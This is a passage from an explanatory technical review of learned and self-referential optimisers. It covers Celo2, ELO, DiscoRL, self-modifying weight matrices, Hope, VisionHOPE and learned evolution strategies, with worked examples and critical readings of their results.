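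The best evidence of how much the learned part of Celo2 contributes is a comparison with Muon, a newer and very good hand-written optimiser that orthogonalises a running average of gradients. One version of Celo2 differs from Muon only in that it orthogonalises the output of the learned network instead. On a language model with 124 million parameters, this version had a lower loss than Muon for most of the run. It ended at 3.3559 and Muon at 3.3564, a difference so small that it could easily be chance. In this comparison, the learned network worked about as well as the running average it replaced.

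Celo2 is not an example of self-training. Persistent evolution strategies estimated the gradients for its network, and Moudgil and colleagues describe Adam as the typical choice for turning such estimates into weight changes. But Celo2's outer training took little computation, which makes it more practical to run the comparison missing from the 2021 work, between a self-trained population and a matching one trained by Adam. If self-training needed about as much computation, training two such populations of ten optimisers each would take about 90 hours in total on one graphics processor.

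### Imitation of hand-written optimisers

Celo2's training runs lasted between 100 and 2,000 steps, while useful models often need tens of thousands. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) introduces ELO, a method for closing this gap with little computation. Most training methods start every run from a new random model, so they use much of their computation on early steps that the optimiser already handles well. After each run, ELO saves the point at which the loss was lowest, which is usually just before the run stalls or diverges. The next run starts from a saved point with probability 0.8. A chain of such runs can reach tens of thousands of steps.

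An untrained optimiser does badly if it starts at such difficult points. When Huang and colleagues used saved points alone, outer training became unstable. They therefore had the new optimiser begin by imitating a hand-written one, which they call the expert. At each step, both propose a new value for every parameter w of the model, and ELO mixes them:

new w = (1 − a) × expert's value + a × learned optimiser's value

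The mixing weight a rises from 0 to 1 over the course of outer training. Suppose w is 1, and the expert would move it to 0.8 but the half-trained optimiser would move it to 1.4. When a is 0.25, the new value is 0.95, so the model still improves despite the bad proposal. The outer loss shifts in the same proportion, from the difference between the learned optimiser's changes and the expert's to the model's own loss, which allows the learned optimiser to surpass the expert.

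ELO improved Celo2 on every task Huang and colleagues tested, and took about six and a half hours on one processor. The improved version beat both AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. On a standard image benchmark, one type of model reached 76.4% accuracy with the improved version, compared with 75.9% with ordinary Celo2 and 74.0% with AdamW. At 1.3 billion parameters, however, Muon had the lowest loss. Huang and colleagues say that their optimisers transfer less well across model sizes than the best hand-written ones, and think larger-scale outer training may be needed.

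An optimiser with random weights starts poorly. The 2021 population dealt with this by selecting among random trainers, whereas ELO relies on people's existing knowledge, with Muon as the expert for Celo2 and AdamW as the outer optimiser. ELO's approach is a sensible way to get a good optimiser in a few hours of computation, but it makes the learned rule more dependent on hand-written ones.

Other recent work also uses small training sets instead of self-training. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) describes an optimiser with 37,389 weights that learned from just four combinations of network and dataset. During outer training, its memory of past gradients covered 63 steps. In later use, the optimiser stretches that memory over the whole run, in another attempt to make an optimiser work on runs much longer than those it learned from.

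### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, Oh et al. (2025) trained a neural network to produce the loss function used to update the agent. They call the result DiscoRL. As in the 2021 population, the network started with random weights, so the first agents learned from a random update rule.

Hundreds of agents used this same network, each in its own environment. The system measured how well the agents performed after learning, calculated how to change the network's weights to improve their performance, and repeated the process. The agents also made extra predictions. People had not assigned these a meaning, so the network could determine what they were about. Some of these predictions came to anticipate large rewards and other events in the near future.

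Oh and colleagues developed one version of the rule on 57 Atari games and used it unchanged in two other collections of environments. They developed a later version on all three collections and tested both versions on further games, including NetHack. Across these benchmarks, the rules matched or outperformed the best existing ones. The rules also worked for agents with many more parameters than those used to develop them, and results improved with more training environments and greater variety among them.

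This transfer is notable because reinforcement learning algorithms often work poorly outside the environments they were developed for, as Goldie, Wang and colleagues point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025).

Discovering DiscoRL's update rule takes a lot of computation because the software has to differentiate through the agent's gradient steps to find out how a change in the rule would affect a trained agent. The usual method stores intermediate results from every step, so memory use grows with the length of the unroll. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, changed the order in which the software computes these derivatives to avoid storing many of the intermediate results. In a typical case, this cut the memory for those results by up to 95% and the running time by about a quarter. DiscoRL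 used this technique, but the unrolls still had a limited length.

Language models can find new rules with less computation. Goldie and colleagues compared several methods and found that a language model could propose good reinforcement-learning algorithms after trying only a few dozen candidates. But the model needed a good algorithm to start from, whereas DiscoRL started from a random one.

DiscoRL began with random weights and became a strong learning rule, but it is not self-referential. It updates the agents, while a separate procedure that people designed updates DiscoRL. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) likewise classifies such rules as meta-learning and treats self-referential improvement as a separate category.

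Applying DiscoRL to itself would also be less straightforward than having one learned optimiser train another. A learned optimiser can update any weights that have gradients, including those of another optimiser. DiscoRL is designed for agents that take actions and receive rewards, so outer training would first have to be turned into an environment where the actions are changes to the rule and the reward is the agents' later performance. Finding the reward for each action would then require training many agents.

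## From 2022: networks that change all their own weights

The optimisers in the 2021 population changed one another's weights. Other researchers went back to Schmidhuber's 1993 self-referential network, which could alter only one of its weights at a time. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) introduces a matrix that can change all of its entries at every step.

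A 2022 design started from DeltaNet, in which a slow network keeps changing the weights of a fast one. Gradient descent trains the slow network, and its weights then stay fixed. The same researchers had already tried adding a third network to change the slow one, but the network at the top still had fixed weights. In the 2022 design, a single matrix does the work of all these networks.

### One matrix with four outputs

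At each step, the matrix W receives a list of numbers x, which might describe an image and its label. From this it computes an answer y, two further lists called the *key* k and the *query* q, and a number β that sets the learning rate:

y, k, q, β = W × x

The key and the query then go through the same matrix, as if they were inputs:

old value = W × φ(k)

target value = W × φ(q)

Finally, the matrix changes:

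new W = W + σ(β) × (target value − old value) × φ(k)ᵀ

The function φ makes the numbers in a list positive and rescales them to add up to 1, and σ turns β into a number between 0 and 1. The ᵀ means φ(k) is written as a row. Multiplying a column of differences by this row gives a table, called an *outer product*, with one change for each weight.

The last equation is the *delta rule*, which dates from 1960. It corrects a layer's output for some input by adding the error times that input to the weights. Here the matrix computes the input, the target and the learning rate, whereas normally the first two come from training data and a person chooses the third.

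With two input numbers and a two-number answer, W has two columns and seven rows: two each for the answer, the key and the query, and one for the learning rate. The update changes all seven rows, so the changed matrix produces the next key, query and learning rate. Irie and colleagues used four learning rates in their experiments, one for each group of rows.

### An update worked by hand

Suppose the input is (1, 1) and the two rows that produce the answer are (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the answer is (1, 2). The learning-rate row is (1, −1), so β is 0 and σ(β) is 0.5. Suppose also that φ(k) is (0.8, 0.2) and φ(q) is (0.3, 0.7).

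| | First answer row | Second answer row | Learning-rate row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights before | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, −1) |
| Old value | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Target value | 0.3 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Half the difference | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Change to the weights | (−0.2, −0.05) | (0.4, 0.1) | (−0.4, −0.1) |
| Weights after | (0.8, −0.05) | (0.4, 2.1) | (0.6, −1.1) |

The two-by-two block of answer rows now gives (0.63, 0.74) for the key, about a third of the way from the old value to the target. The update also changed the learning-rate row. If the input (1, 1) came again, β would be −0.5, so the learning rate would be 0.38 instead of 0.5 and the next update would be smaller.

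The starting matrix also limits what the layer can turn into later. In the table, the learning-rate row equals the first answer row minus half the second, both before and after the update. With a single learning rate, each update multiplies every row by the same small matrix, so such relations between rows never change. Identical rows stay identical, and a row of zeros stays at zero. If each of the four groups of rows has its own learning rate, relations between groups can change, but those within a group still cannot.

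During outer training, Adam, a form of gradient descent, adjusts that starting matrix according to how well the network performs after changing itself, so the outermost optimiser is still hand-written, as in the 1993 design. Only the self-referential layers change all their own weights; the rest of the network, including the layers that process images, has ordinary weights that stay fixed after training.

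### Learning from a few examples

Irie and colleagues first tested *few-shot learning* on Omniglot, which contains handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, and Mini-ImageNet, which contains colour photographs. The network is given one or five labelled images from each of five classes that were not used in training, and then has to classify another image from one of those classes. Random guessing would give 20% accuracy.

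| Model | Omniglot, one example per class | Mini-ImageNet, one example | Mini-ImageNet, five examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-referential matrix | 97.4% | 47.0% | 61.4% |
| DeltaNet | 97.2% | 47.0% | 62.7% |
| SNAIL, another general sequence model | 99.1% | 45.1% | 55.2% |
| HyperTransformer, designed for few-shot learning | 96.2% | 53.8% | 67.1% |

The self-referential matrix can make useful changes to itself, but it does no better here than DeltaNet, whose slow network never changes. It did use fewer trained parameters on Mini-ImageNet (3.6 million against 5.5 million). Outer training was also unreliable in many configurations, and with some random starting points accuracy stayed near 20% throughout.

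A network that can change how it learns should have a larger advantage when the task changes. In the next test, the network classified a stream of images and received each correct label one step late. After 74 steps, the images switched without warning from Omniglot to Mini-ImageNet. The self-referential matrix and DeltaNet had nearly the same accuracy before the switch, at 92.3% and 92.2%. After it, the self-referential matrix reached 53.3% and DeltaNet 50.4%. When the order was reversed, the self-referential matrix led by slightly more on Omniglot than it had when Omniglot came first. This is modest evidence that changing the slow weights helps a network adjust to a new task.

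### Six games at once

The third test used ProcGen, a set of video games whose levels are generated by a program, so researchers can test agents on levels the agents have not seen. Irie and colleagues trained each agent on six games together for 300 million steps. On new levels, the self-referential agent had an average normalised score of 20.0, compared with 18.6 for DeltaNet and 15.3 for the same agent without self-modification. Each model had three training runs, and the scores varied by nearly 2 points, so the lead over DeltaNet could be due to chance, but the lead over the agent without self-modification is more convincing.

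In the game Bigfish, agents with and without self-modification did about equally well when they trained on that game alone. When they trained on all six games, the agent without self-modification scored 4.7 on new Bigfish levels and the self-modifying one scored 9.0. That fits the idea that the matrix adapts itself to whichever game the agent is playing, although both scores were well below the 15.8 that the agent without self-modification reached when it trained only on Bigfish.

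The changes had to build up over a whole episode to be useful. When Irie and colleagues reset the matrix to its starting values after every 50 steps, the score fell to 16.1, close to the result without self-modification.

It is harder to tell whether the network learned to control its own learning. In the games, all four learning rates stayed between 0.50 and 0.65, although they could have taken any value from 0 to 1. This narrow range doesn't rule out more elaborate control, because the keys and queries also determine each weight change, but Irie and colleagues could not interpret the changes any further. They planned to design tasks that specifically measure self-improvement. They also warn that nothing guarantees the self-modifications will keep serving the outer training objective over a long run.

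### Fitness monotonic execution

Kirsch and Schmidhuber took a version of the same matrix and removed gradient descent. Their method, *fitness monotonic execution*, starts with a random network and relies on selection alone:

1. Put one randomly initialised network into a pool.
2. Pick a network from the pool, favouring those with a higher average reward per step.
3. Run a copy of it for 1,000 steps. It receives inputs, takes actions and changes its own weights throughout.
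4. Add the changed network to the pool, with the average reward it earned.
5. Go back to step 2.

"Monotonic" means that a network with a better score always gets at least as much running time as one with a worse score. The original network stays in the pool, so it can be picked again and produce different successors. They differ because randomness in the choice of actions and in the environment gives each copy different inputs, which lead it to change itself differently. Kirsch and Schmidhuber also tried feeding in random noise, but it didn't help when there was already enough randomness.

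Kirsch and Schmidhuber divide the current range of scores into 100 equal buckets. To select a network, they first choose a bucket, with exponentially higher chances for better buckets, and then choose a network from it. The buckets are meant to limit the running time that goes to bad networks, which will make up most of the pool early on. If each network's chance of selection depended only on its own score, a thousand bad networks could together take most of the running time from ten good ones. Each bucket keeps only its 100 most recent networks, so the pool never holds more than 10,000.

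Selection strongly favours networks with good scores. The base of the exponential is e²⁰, or about 485 million. If that is the ratio between the chances of the best and worst buckets, each bucket is about 1.2 times as likely to be chosen as the one below it, and the top ten receive about 87% of the runs. The worst networks would almost never run again, but those slightly below the best would still have a reasonable chance.

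This method keeps many histories at once, which can run in parallel, whereas the success-story algorithm follows one history and undoes its recent changes.

### Why some variables must be reused

Kirsch and Schmidhuber also ask what a network needs in order to change everything about itself. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights but produces only 100 output values at a time. If each output value could affect only one weight, 9,900 weights would never change. Some values therefore have to be used in several changes, which Kirsch and Schmidhuber call *variable sharing*.

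Their proof is a counting argument. Suppose a system has three variables and must compute a new value for each. If every variable is used only once, each new value can depend on just one old value, and the system splits into parts that never affect one another. If one new value depends on two old ones, only one unused variable is left for the other two new values, so some variable must be used again.

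The outer product lets a network compute changes to all its weights from far fewer numbers. Multiplying each number in one list of 100 by each number in another gives a table of 10,000 changes. These changes are not independent, because every row of the table is a multiple of the same list. The network can therefore change all its weights at once, but it can't always make the best change to each one, and more complicated changes take several steps.

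### The same functions with ordinary memory

They also observe that self-reference may be unnecessary. A recurrent network with fixed weights can store a copy of all the weights of a self-referential network, if its memory is large enough. Its fixed weights can then perform the self-referential network's calculations on that copy, including the weight updates, so the two networks give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs.

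The reverse is easier to show, because a network with memory is a self-referential network that doesn't change some of its variables. So if gradient descent sets the starting values, as it did for the 2022 matrix, self-reference doesn't let a network represent any more functions.

It may still make some functions easier to find or reduce the computation they need. A self-referential layer of width 100 can change thousands of weights as it runs, while the memory of a standard recurrent layer that wide holds about 100 numbers. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) reports results on simple pattern-recognition tasks that are consistent with this. On parity, which means tracking whether a count is odd or even, DeltaNet scored 98.2% on one set of test strings and 10.1% on another, whereas the self-referential matrix scored 100% on both. Making the slow weights changeable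 solved DeltaNet's problem, but the older LSTM, whose weights stay fixed, also scored 100% on both sets.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber argue that self-reference is necessary without gradient descent, because in a network that changes only its memory, the fixed weights would keep their random values. This is a good reason to prefer self-reference, but not a proof that it is necessary. They acknowledge in a footnote that some fixed random weights might still let the memory develop any behaviour the task needs, but they did not test this.

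### A two-armed bandit and a balancing pole

Kirsch and Schmidhuber tested a small network of three self-referential layers with 32 hidden units each. Their baseline was hill climbing with random noise, and they tuned the size of the noise.

In a *two-armed bandit*, an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, or arms. In this one, one arm always gave a reward of 1 and the other gave 0. After about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection, the method had found a network that always chose the rewarded arm. Hill climbing was just as effective, which is unsurprising because a network that always picks the same arm doesn't need to learn anything, and half of all such networks pick the right one.

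In Cartpole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The self-modifying networks improved faster than hill climbing over five random seeds. Kirsch and Schmidhuber take this as a sign that selection had favoured networks that were better at changing themselves, as well as networks that balanced the pole better.

Another possible explanation is that the self-referential matrix's changes suited Cartpole better from the start, even if the way of making them never improved. Random noise changes every weight separately, while the matrix makes patterned changes that depend on what the network has just seen. The researchers could have tested this by comparing the changes made by early and late networks, for example by starting both from equally good policies and counting how often a change raised the score. The final policy was also weak, balancing the pole for about 100 steps, while the standard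 versions of the task run for up to 200 or 500.

In the last test, Kirsch and Schmidhuber swapped the two arms of the bandit at random intervals, so no fixed choice would keep earning rewards. When the networks received their last reward as an input, the method found networks that switched arms after a swap. Without that input, they failed to adapt. This is real learning, but very limited, because with payouts of 1 and 0 a network only has to stay after a 1 and switch after a 0, which requires remembering only its last choice.

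### Is selection a meta-optimiser after all?

Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether fitness monotonic execution is itself a minimal meta-optimiser, because an optimiser usually defines how feedback changes a solution.

By that definition, though, their own hill-climbing baseline would hardly count as an optimiser either, because its noise takes no account of the score, which affects only which version survives. If selection makes hill climbing an optimiser, then fitness monotonic execution is one too, since it also selects by score.

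It does remove the rule for proposing changes, so nobody has to choose the size of a mutation or the form of a gradient step. But some choices with a similar effect remain. The design of the matrix determines what kinds of change are possible, and the scale of the random starting weights affects how large the first changes are. People also chose the length of each run, the number of buckets and the strength of the preference for good scores. The length of a run probably matters most. A change that lowers the reward for 2,000 steps and then raises it would put its successors in a worse bucket before the reward rose, which is much like the bias from short unrolls.

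The network also cannot change its own structure. Kirsch and Schmidhuber point out that it could be allowed to add or remove units, because selection doesn't need derivatives. They describe their experiments as minimal and hope to encourage larger ones. The best-known later designs for self-modifying networks have returned to using gradient descent to set the starting weights.

### Remembering earlier tasks

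A network that keeps changing itself may overwrite what it learned before. In ordinary training, this is called *catastrophic forgetting*. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023) found in *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* that it also happens in self-referential networks. When a network processed examples of one task and then another, its accuracy on the first fell to about 20%, no better than guessing.

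The network forgot earlier tasks because the outer loss had rewarded it only for learning the current one. During outer training, the researchers saw forgetting get worse just as the network became able to learn new tasks. Learning rules that don't preserve old knowledge seem to be easier for gradient descent to find than ones that do.

They therefore changed the outer loss. For two tasks A and B, it now added up three errors:

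- the error on A after reading examples of A
- the error on B after reading examples of A and then B
- the error on A after reading examples of A and then B

With the third error included, the networks kept their skill on the first task. In one case, learning to classify photographs even improved a network's accuracy on the handwritten digits it had learned earlier.

Split-MNIST is a standard test in which a model learns the ten digits two at a time and cannot go back to earlier examples. In the hardest version, the model must choose among all ten digits. A model that trains on all the digits together gets nearly everything right, but ordinary gradient descent on the split version reached only 19.5% because it remembered only the last pair. Elastic weight consolidation, a hand-designed method that discourages changes to important weights, scored about the same, at 19.8%. The best previous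 meta-learned method reached 79.0%, and the self-referential network reached 84.3% after further outer training on sequences of five tasks.

This is a strong result for a learned rule on a small problem, but it did not carry over well to harder ones. Irie and colleagues added self-referential layers to a large pretrained image model and tested it on simplified versions of two harder benchmarks, where it scored 68.3% and 61.5%. Methods that adapt such models with learned prompts had scored between 81% and 88% on the full versions. Part of the problem was that the network's outer training used only two datasets, and it struggled with some of the new tasks even when it learned each one separately.

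The image-processing layers were again fixed. Irie and colleagues also built a network in which the self-referential matrix replaced every linear layer, including those that process the image, but it was too slow for experiments.

### Hope and memories that set their own targets

The self-referential matrix is slow partly because each update has to wait for the previous one. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz and colleagues present Hope, a language model whose self-modifying part can process many words in parallel. Hope builds on Titans, an earlier design in which a small neural network serves as a memory and keeps training while the model reads.

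Hope divides the work of the single matrix among several such memories. One stores content. Others produce the key, the value, the learning rate η and a retention factor α, which determines how much old content survives. All of them change as the model reads. Behrouz and colleagues use small two-layer networks, but the update is easiest to see when each memory is a matrix M:

new M = α × M − η × (M × k) × kᵀ − η × (M × k − M × v) × kᵀ

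The first term keeps most of the old content, and the second removes part of what the memory had stored under the key k. The third is a step of gradient descent that brings the memory's output for k closer to a target. Most designs of this kind use the value v as the target for every memory, but in Hope each memory computes its own target, M × v. This makes the update self-referential, because what a memory learns depends on what it already contains.

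Hope divides the text into chunks to allow parallel processing. Within a chunk, all the keys, values, targets and rates come from the memories as they were when the chunk began, so changes to the memories affect their own learning only from the next chunk. The layer that produces the query stays fixed while the model reads, and outer training with AdamW sets the starting state of every memory.

A version of Hope with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens (words or word pieces), averaged 58.0% on a set of language and reasoning tests, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a standard Transformer, the usual design for language models. But Hope was much worse than a Transformer at finding several facts in a long text. In one test with texts of about 16,000 tokens, Hope found 14.8% of the facts and the Transformer found 61.4%. A Transformer keeps every word available, whereas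 Hope has to compress the text into memories of a fixed size.

It is hard to tell how much of Hope's success comes from self-modification, because the model has another new component, a chain of ordinary layers that update at different speeds. Several of the best results on continual learning, including one in which a model learned two unfamiliar languages in turn, came from existing language models that had been given these layers but not the self-modifying memories.

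The best evidence comes from removing one part at a time. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Version of Hope | Perplexity | Reasoning accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 12.24 | 58.1% |
| Without the layers that update at different speeds | 13.04 | 57.3% |
| Key produced by fixed weights | 13.77 | 56.9% |
| Value produced by fixed weights | 13.90 | 55.1% |

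Fixing the weights that produce keys or values hurt performance more than removing the other new component, so letting those weights adapt during reading helps. None of these versions gave the memories an ordinary shared target with everything else unchanged, so the table does not show whether it helps for a memory to set its own target.

Behrouz and colleagues say that Hope does not solve catastrophic forgetting in general, because a network with limited capacity has to forget some things to make room for others.

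### Runaway updates in VisionHOPE

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionHOPE*, adapted Hope's self-modifying memories to images and found that training broke down. The reason is clear from the equation for M. Every term contains M, so an update simply multiplies the memory by some factor. When M, k and v are single numbers, the equation becomes

new M = M × [α − ηk² − η(k − v)k]

If the factor in brackets is larger than 1, the memory grows. The memory that produces v grows by the same factor, so the next v is larger, which makes the next factor larger still.

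For example, suppose the same input arrives repeatedly, with α at 0.9 and η at 0.5. VisionHOPE rescales its keys, so k stays at 1. The value starts at 4. The last column shows the effect of capping the learning rate, the remedy that Peng and colleagues propose.

| Updates so far | Value without a cap | Value with the cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 28 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 393 | 3.6 |

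The first limit keeps the learning rate below (1 − α) divided by the distance between the key and the value. In the first update, that distance is 3, so the learning rate falls from 0.5 to about 0.033. The limit is gradual, so small learning rates hardly change. A second limit stops the network from overcorrecting what it has stored under a key. Peng and colleagues prove that, with both limits, no memory can grow in overall size as the network moves across an image.

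Without the cap, the numbers overflowed early in training. Removing the second limit left accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, unchanged at 82.3%, because that limit affected fewer than one update in 20,000. Hope had trained on text without the cap, so the instability may depend on the kind of data or on VisionHOPE's use of simple matrices as memories.

The guarantee also places a human-chosen limit on self-modification. A memory can rotate or shrink what outer training put there, but it cannot grow beyond its initial size. A network free to change its own learning rate by any amount could learn faster, but it could also ruin its own weights within a few steps.

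Self-modification improved VisionHOPE's accuracy only slightly. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points, to 81.7%, when only the content memory could change and the memories for keys, values, learning rate and retention stayed fixed. Peng and colleagues give one figure for each version, so some of that gap could be chance. Refreshing the keys, values and rates after every 14 patches of the image, instead of after every patch, lowered accuracy only from 82.4% to 82.3% and made the model run almost three times as fast.

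For each new image, the memories return to the starting values that AdamW found in outer training, so the network doesn't keep any changes it made to its own learning while processing the previous image.

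## 2022 to 2024: evolution strategies that evolve themselves

Most self-modifying networks still rely on gradient descent for their starting weights. An evolution strategy (ES) needs only scores, so it can search for anything researchers can score, including a better ES. *Discovering Evolution Strategies via Meta-Black-Box Optimization* (Lange, Schaul and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned ES with so few weights that it could search for its own replacement.

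### How the learned strategy moves

The strategy keeps a mean and a spread for each number in the solution. In every generation it samples candidates around the mean, scores them, and gives each candidate xⱼ a *recombination weight* rⱼ, which is its share of influence on the next mean. These weights add up to 1. The update is

new mean = (1 − a) × mean + a × sum of rⱼ × xⱼ

new spread = (1 − b) × spread + b × √(sum of rⱼ × (xⱼ − mean)²)

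where a and b are learning rates between 0 and 1. Hand-written strategies usually fix both rates and assign the recombination weights by rank, for instance equal weights for the better half and zero for the rest. The *learned evolution strategy* (LES) computes the weights and the rates afresh in every generation, using two small networks with fewer than 500 weights between them.

In this example, the loss is again w², the mean is 1 and the spread is 0.5. The four candidates are 0.4, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.6, with a = 1 and b = 0.1.

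| Recombination weights, best candidate first | New mean | New spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Equal weights ignore the scores, so the mean moves at random. Putting all the weight on the best candidate moves the mean to that candidate, much like hill climbing. This is fastest here, but when scores are noisy, the candidate with the best score may only have been lucky, so averaging several good ones is safer. LES can produce either behaviour or anything in between.

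The first network describes each candidate with three numbers: how far its score lies from the average, its rank, and whether it beat the best earlier score. It then uses *attention*, the operation that Transformers use to relate words to one another:

r = softmax(softmax(Q × Kᵀ / √8) × V)

Q and K hold eight numbers for each candidate and V holds one, all computed from the three inputs with learned weights. Softmax turns a list into positive numbers that add up to 1. The inner softmax determines how much each candidate's result draws on the values of the others, and the outer one turns the results into recombination weights.

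The order of the candidates is arbitrary because they are random draws. Attention applies the same network weights to every candidate, so if candidates change places, their recombination weights move with them and both sums in the update stay the same. The shared weights also work for other population sizes, so an LES trained with 16 candidates can run with 256. A network with separate weights for each position in the list could learn to favour some positions, and it would work for only one population size.

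The second network sets the learning rates a and b separately for each number in the solution. Its inputs are the generation count and running averages of the search's recent movement over three time scales.

### Outer training with CMA-ES

Ordinary outer training of LES uses CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), a widely used hand-written ES. CMA-ES samples more widely along directions that have recently improved results, including directions that change several parameters at once. Each sample is a complete set of LES weights, and CMA-ES tries 256 of them in each of 1,500 outer generations.

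To score one set of weights, Lange and colleagues run an LES with those weights on 128 small tasks, for 50 generations of 16 candidates each. The tasks are standard test functions with 2 to 10 variables, some smooth and some full of local minima, with added noise and a randomly placed optimum. The raw score is the best value found during the run. Because some functions have much larger values than others, the researchers rescale the scores within each task before combining them. They test all 256 versions on the same tasks with the same random numbers, so that differences in score come from the weights.

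Outer training requires about 39 billion function evaluations, but the functions are so simple that it takes about an hour on one GPU.

LES worked on problems quite unlike the ones it was trained on. It evolved networks with thousands of weights to classify images and control simulated robots, and on a small budget it beat the hand-written strategies on 5 of 7 tasks. Training on more kinds of test function improved the results on robot control.

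What it had learned was fairly simple. Its learning rates soon settled to constants, and replacing them with fixed values (1 for the mean and 0.1 for the spread) did little harm. Replacing the learned recombination weights with the usual equal shares for the better half did hurt. Lange and colleagues found that one formula reproduces the learned weights well. If p is a candidate's position, from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst, its weight is proportional to

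exp(−20 × S(12.5 × (p − 0.5)))

where S(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For four candidates this gives the third row of the table above. In a large population, the best quarter share nearly 90% of the weight and the worse half get almost none. A hand-coded strategy with this formula and fixed learning rates did about as well on the robots as LES.

LES did much worse in a later test. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Task-free Adaptive Meta Black-box Optimization*, trained an LES on 8 test functions and tried it on 16 others with 500 variables each. CMA-ES had the better average result on 11 of the 16, and LES did worse than random search on 5. LES has a separate spread for each variable and cannot represent correlations between them. Lange and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but it hardly explains losing to random search. How well an LES generalises probably depends heavily on the functions it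 trained on and how much the new problems differ from them.

### The LES that searches for its successor

In the self-referential version, an LES takes the place of CMA-ES:

1. Start with an outer LES that has random weights.
2. Sample candidate sets of LES weights around the current mean, and score each one on the test functions.
3. Give the scores to the outer LES, which updates the mean and spread of the search.
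4. Every five generations, check whether a candidate has improved on the best score so far. If so, copy its weights into the outer LES, move the mean of the search to those weights, and reset the spread to 0.1.
5. Go back to step 2.

The search optimises the weights of its own update rule, so it is self-referential in the strict sense.

The outer LES starts with random parameters, so its recombination weights have no reliable connection to the candidates' quality. It may weight all candidates about equally, as in the first row of the table, or even favour the bad ones. Progress at this stage comes only from step 4, which keeps any candidate that beats the record and samples around it. Lange and colleagues therefore describe the early phase as random search with hill climbing.

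Suppose a candidate that gives slightly more weight to good scores sets a new record and takes over. The mean then drifts towards better candidates between checks, so the samples at the next check should be better than pure noise would have produced. This makes it easier to find an LES that gives good scores even more weight.

This is a demanding use of LES, because it trains on problems with at most ten variables and here must search over hundreds. But the target is easy. If a single curve from rank to weight accounts for most of what a good LES does, a random network only has to learn to weight good candidates much more than bad ones.

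### Frozen, self-trained and CMA-ES

Lange and colleagues compared three outer optimisers over five runs: CMA-ES, the self-referential loop, and an LES that CMA-ES had already trained, with its weights then frozen. The frozen LES raised the score on the test functions fastest. But the new LES it produced did not generalise well to robot control, whereas those from CMA-ES and the self-referential loop did.

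So self-training from random weights worked in repeated runs that needed very little computation, whereas the 2021 population of gradient-based optimisers came from a single enormous run. Like the frozen optimiser of 2020, the frozen LES also showed that a learned optimiser can train others of its own kind, although the optimiser it trained was worse than it looked during training.

To explain the difference, Lange and colleagues speculate that self-training acts as *regularisation*, meaning that it discourages a system from fitting its training tasks too closely. An LES in the loop has to do well on the test functions and also improve itself, which is a very different problem. A rule that only exploits quirks of the test functions should fail to improve itself.

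The guess is reasonable, but the LES trained by CMA-ES also generalised, even though it never had to improve itself. The failure of the frozen LES may be what needs explaining.

The selection pressure for self-improvement is also weaker than it sounds. A candidate takes over the search based only on its score on the test functions. If it is a poor outer optimiser, it stays in place until another candidate beats its score. Every LES in the chain except the last must have led to a better one, but random sampling around a good starting point can sometimes find a better LES even when the outer optimiser is poor.

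At least two other explanations are possible. The self-referential loop resets the spread to 0.1 after each improvement, which keeps the search from settling into a narrow solution that suits only the training functions. The resets also divide the search into shorter stretches. LES trains on runs of 50 generations, and Lange and colleagues report that its learning-rate network can perform poorly over long ones. A frozen LES guiding a search of 1,500 generations would be used at 30 times its training length.

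Two further runs would help to choose between these explanations. One would give the frozen LES the same resets, to see whether the strategies it produces then generalise. The other would keep the outer LES random throughout but retain the replacement of the mean and the resets. If this matched the full loop, hill climbing would explain the result and the improving update rule would have contributed nothing. The paper reports neither run, though each would take only about an hour.

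People chose the test functions, the score, the three inputs for each candidate and the form of the update. They also wrote the replacement step, which produces all the improvement at the beginning. As in fitness monotonic execution, a simple hand-written selection rule improves a random system until its own changes start to help.

### A Transformer that imitates evolution strategies

LES sees only the current generation's scores and a few running averages. Lange, Tian and Tang (2024), in *Evolution Transformer*, replaced it with a Transformer of about 300,000 weights that reads several past generations, including where the candidates were, how they scored and how the mean and spread moved. For each variable it produces two numbers, p and q:

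new mean = mean + spread × p

new spread = spread × exp(q)

The exponential keeps the spread positive, as it does in the old log-normal rule for mutation sizes.

A network this large is hard to train by sampling weights and scoring them, so Lange and colleagues mainly used *distillation*, in which one system learns to imitate another. They ran hand-written strategies, the teachers, on five test functions and recorded each run's *trajectory*, its full history of candidates, scores and updates. They then used gradient descent to train the Transformer to predict the teacher's next mean and spread. The Transformer learned to imitate four quite different teachers. It could also evolve networks that control simulated robots, after training on problems with only five variables.

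Imitation does not reward the Transformer for outperforming its teacher. The researchers therefore tried outer training with a simplified form of CMA-ES, which scored 256 versions of the Transformer in each of 1,000 generations. Starting from a distilled Transformer, the outer training quickly improved results on the test functions but badly damaged the Transformer's ability to train neural networks. The frozen LES had failed in much the same way, improving quickly on the training functions but performing poorly elsewhere.

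### Self-referential distillation

The other way past the teacher was to do without one. In *self-referential distillation*, the Transformer starts with random weights and learns from altered copies of itself:

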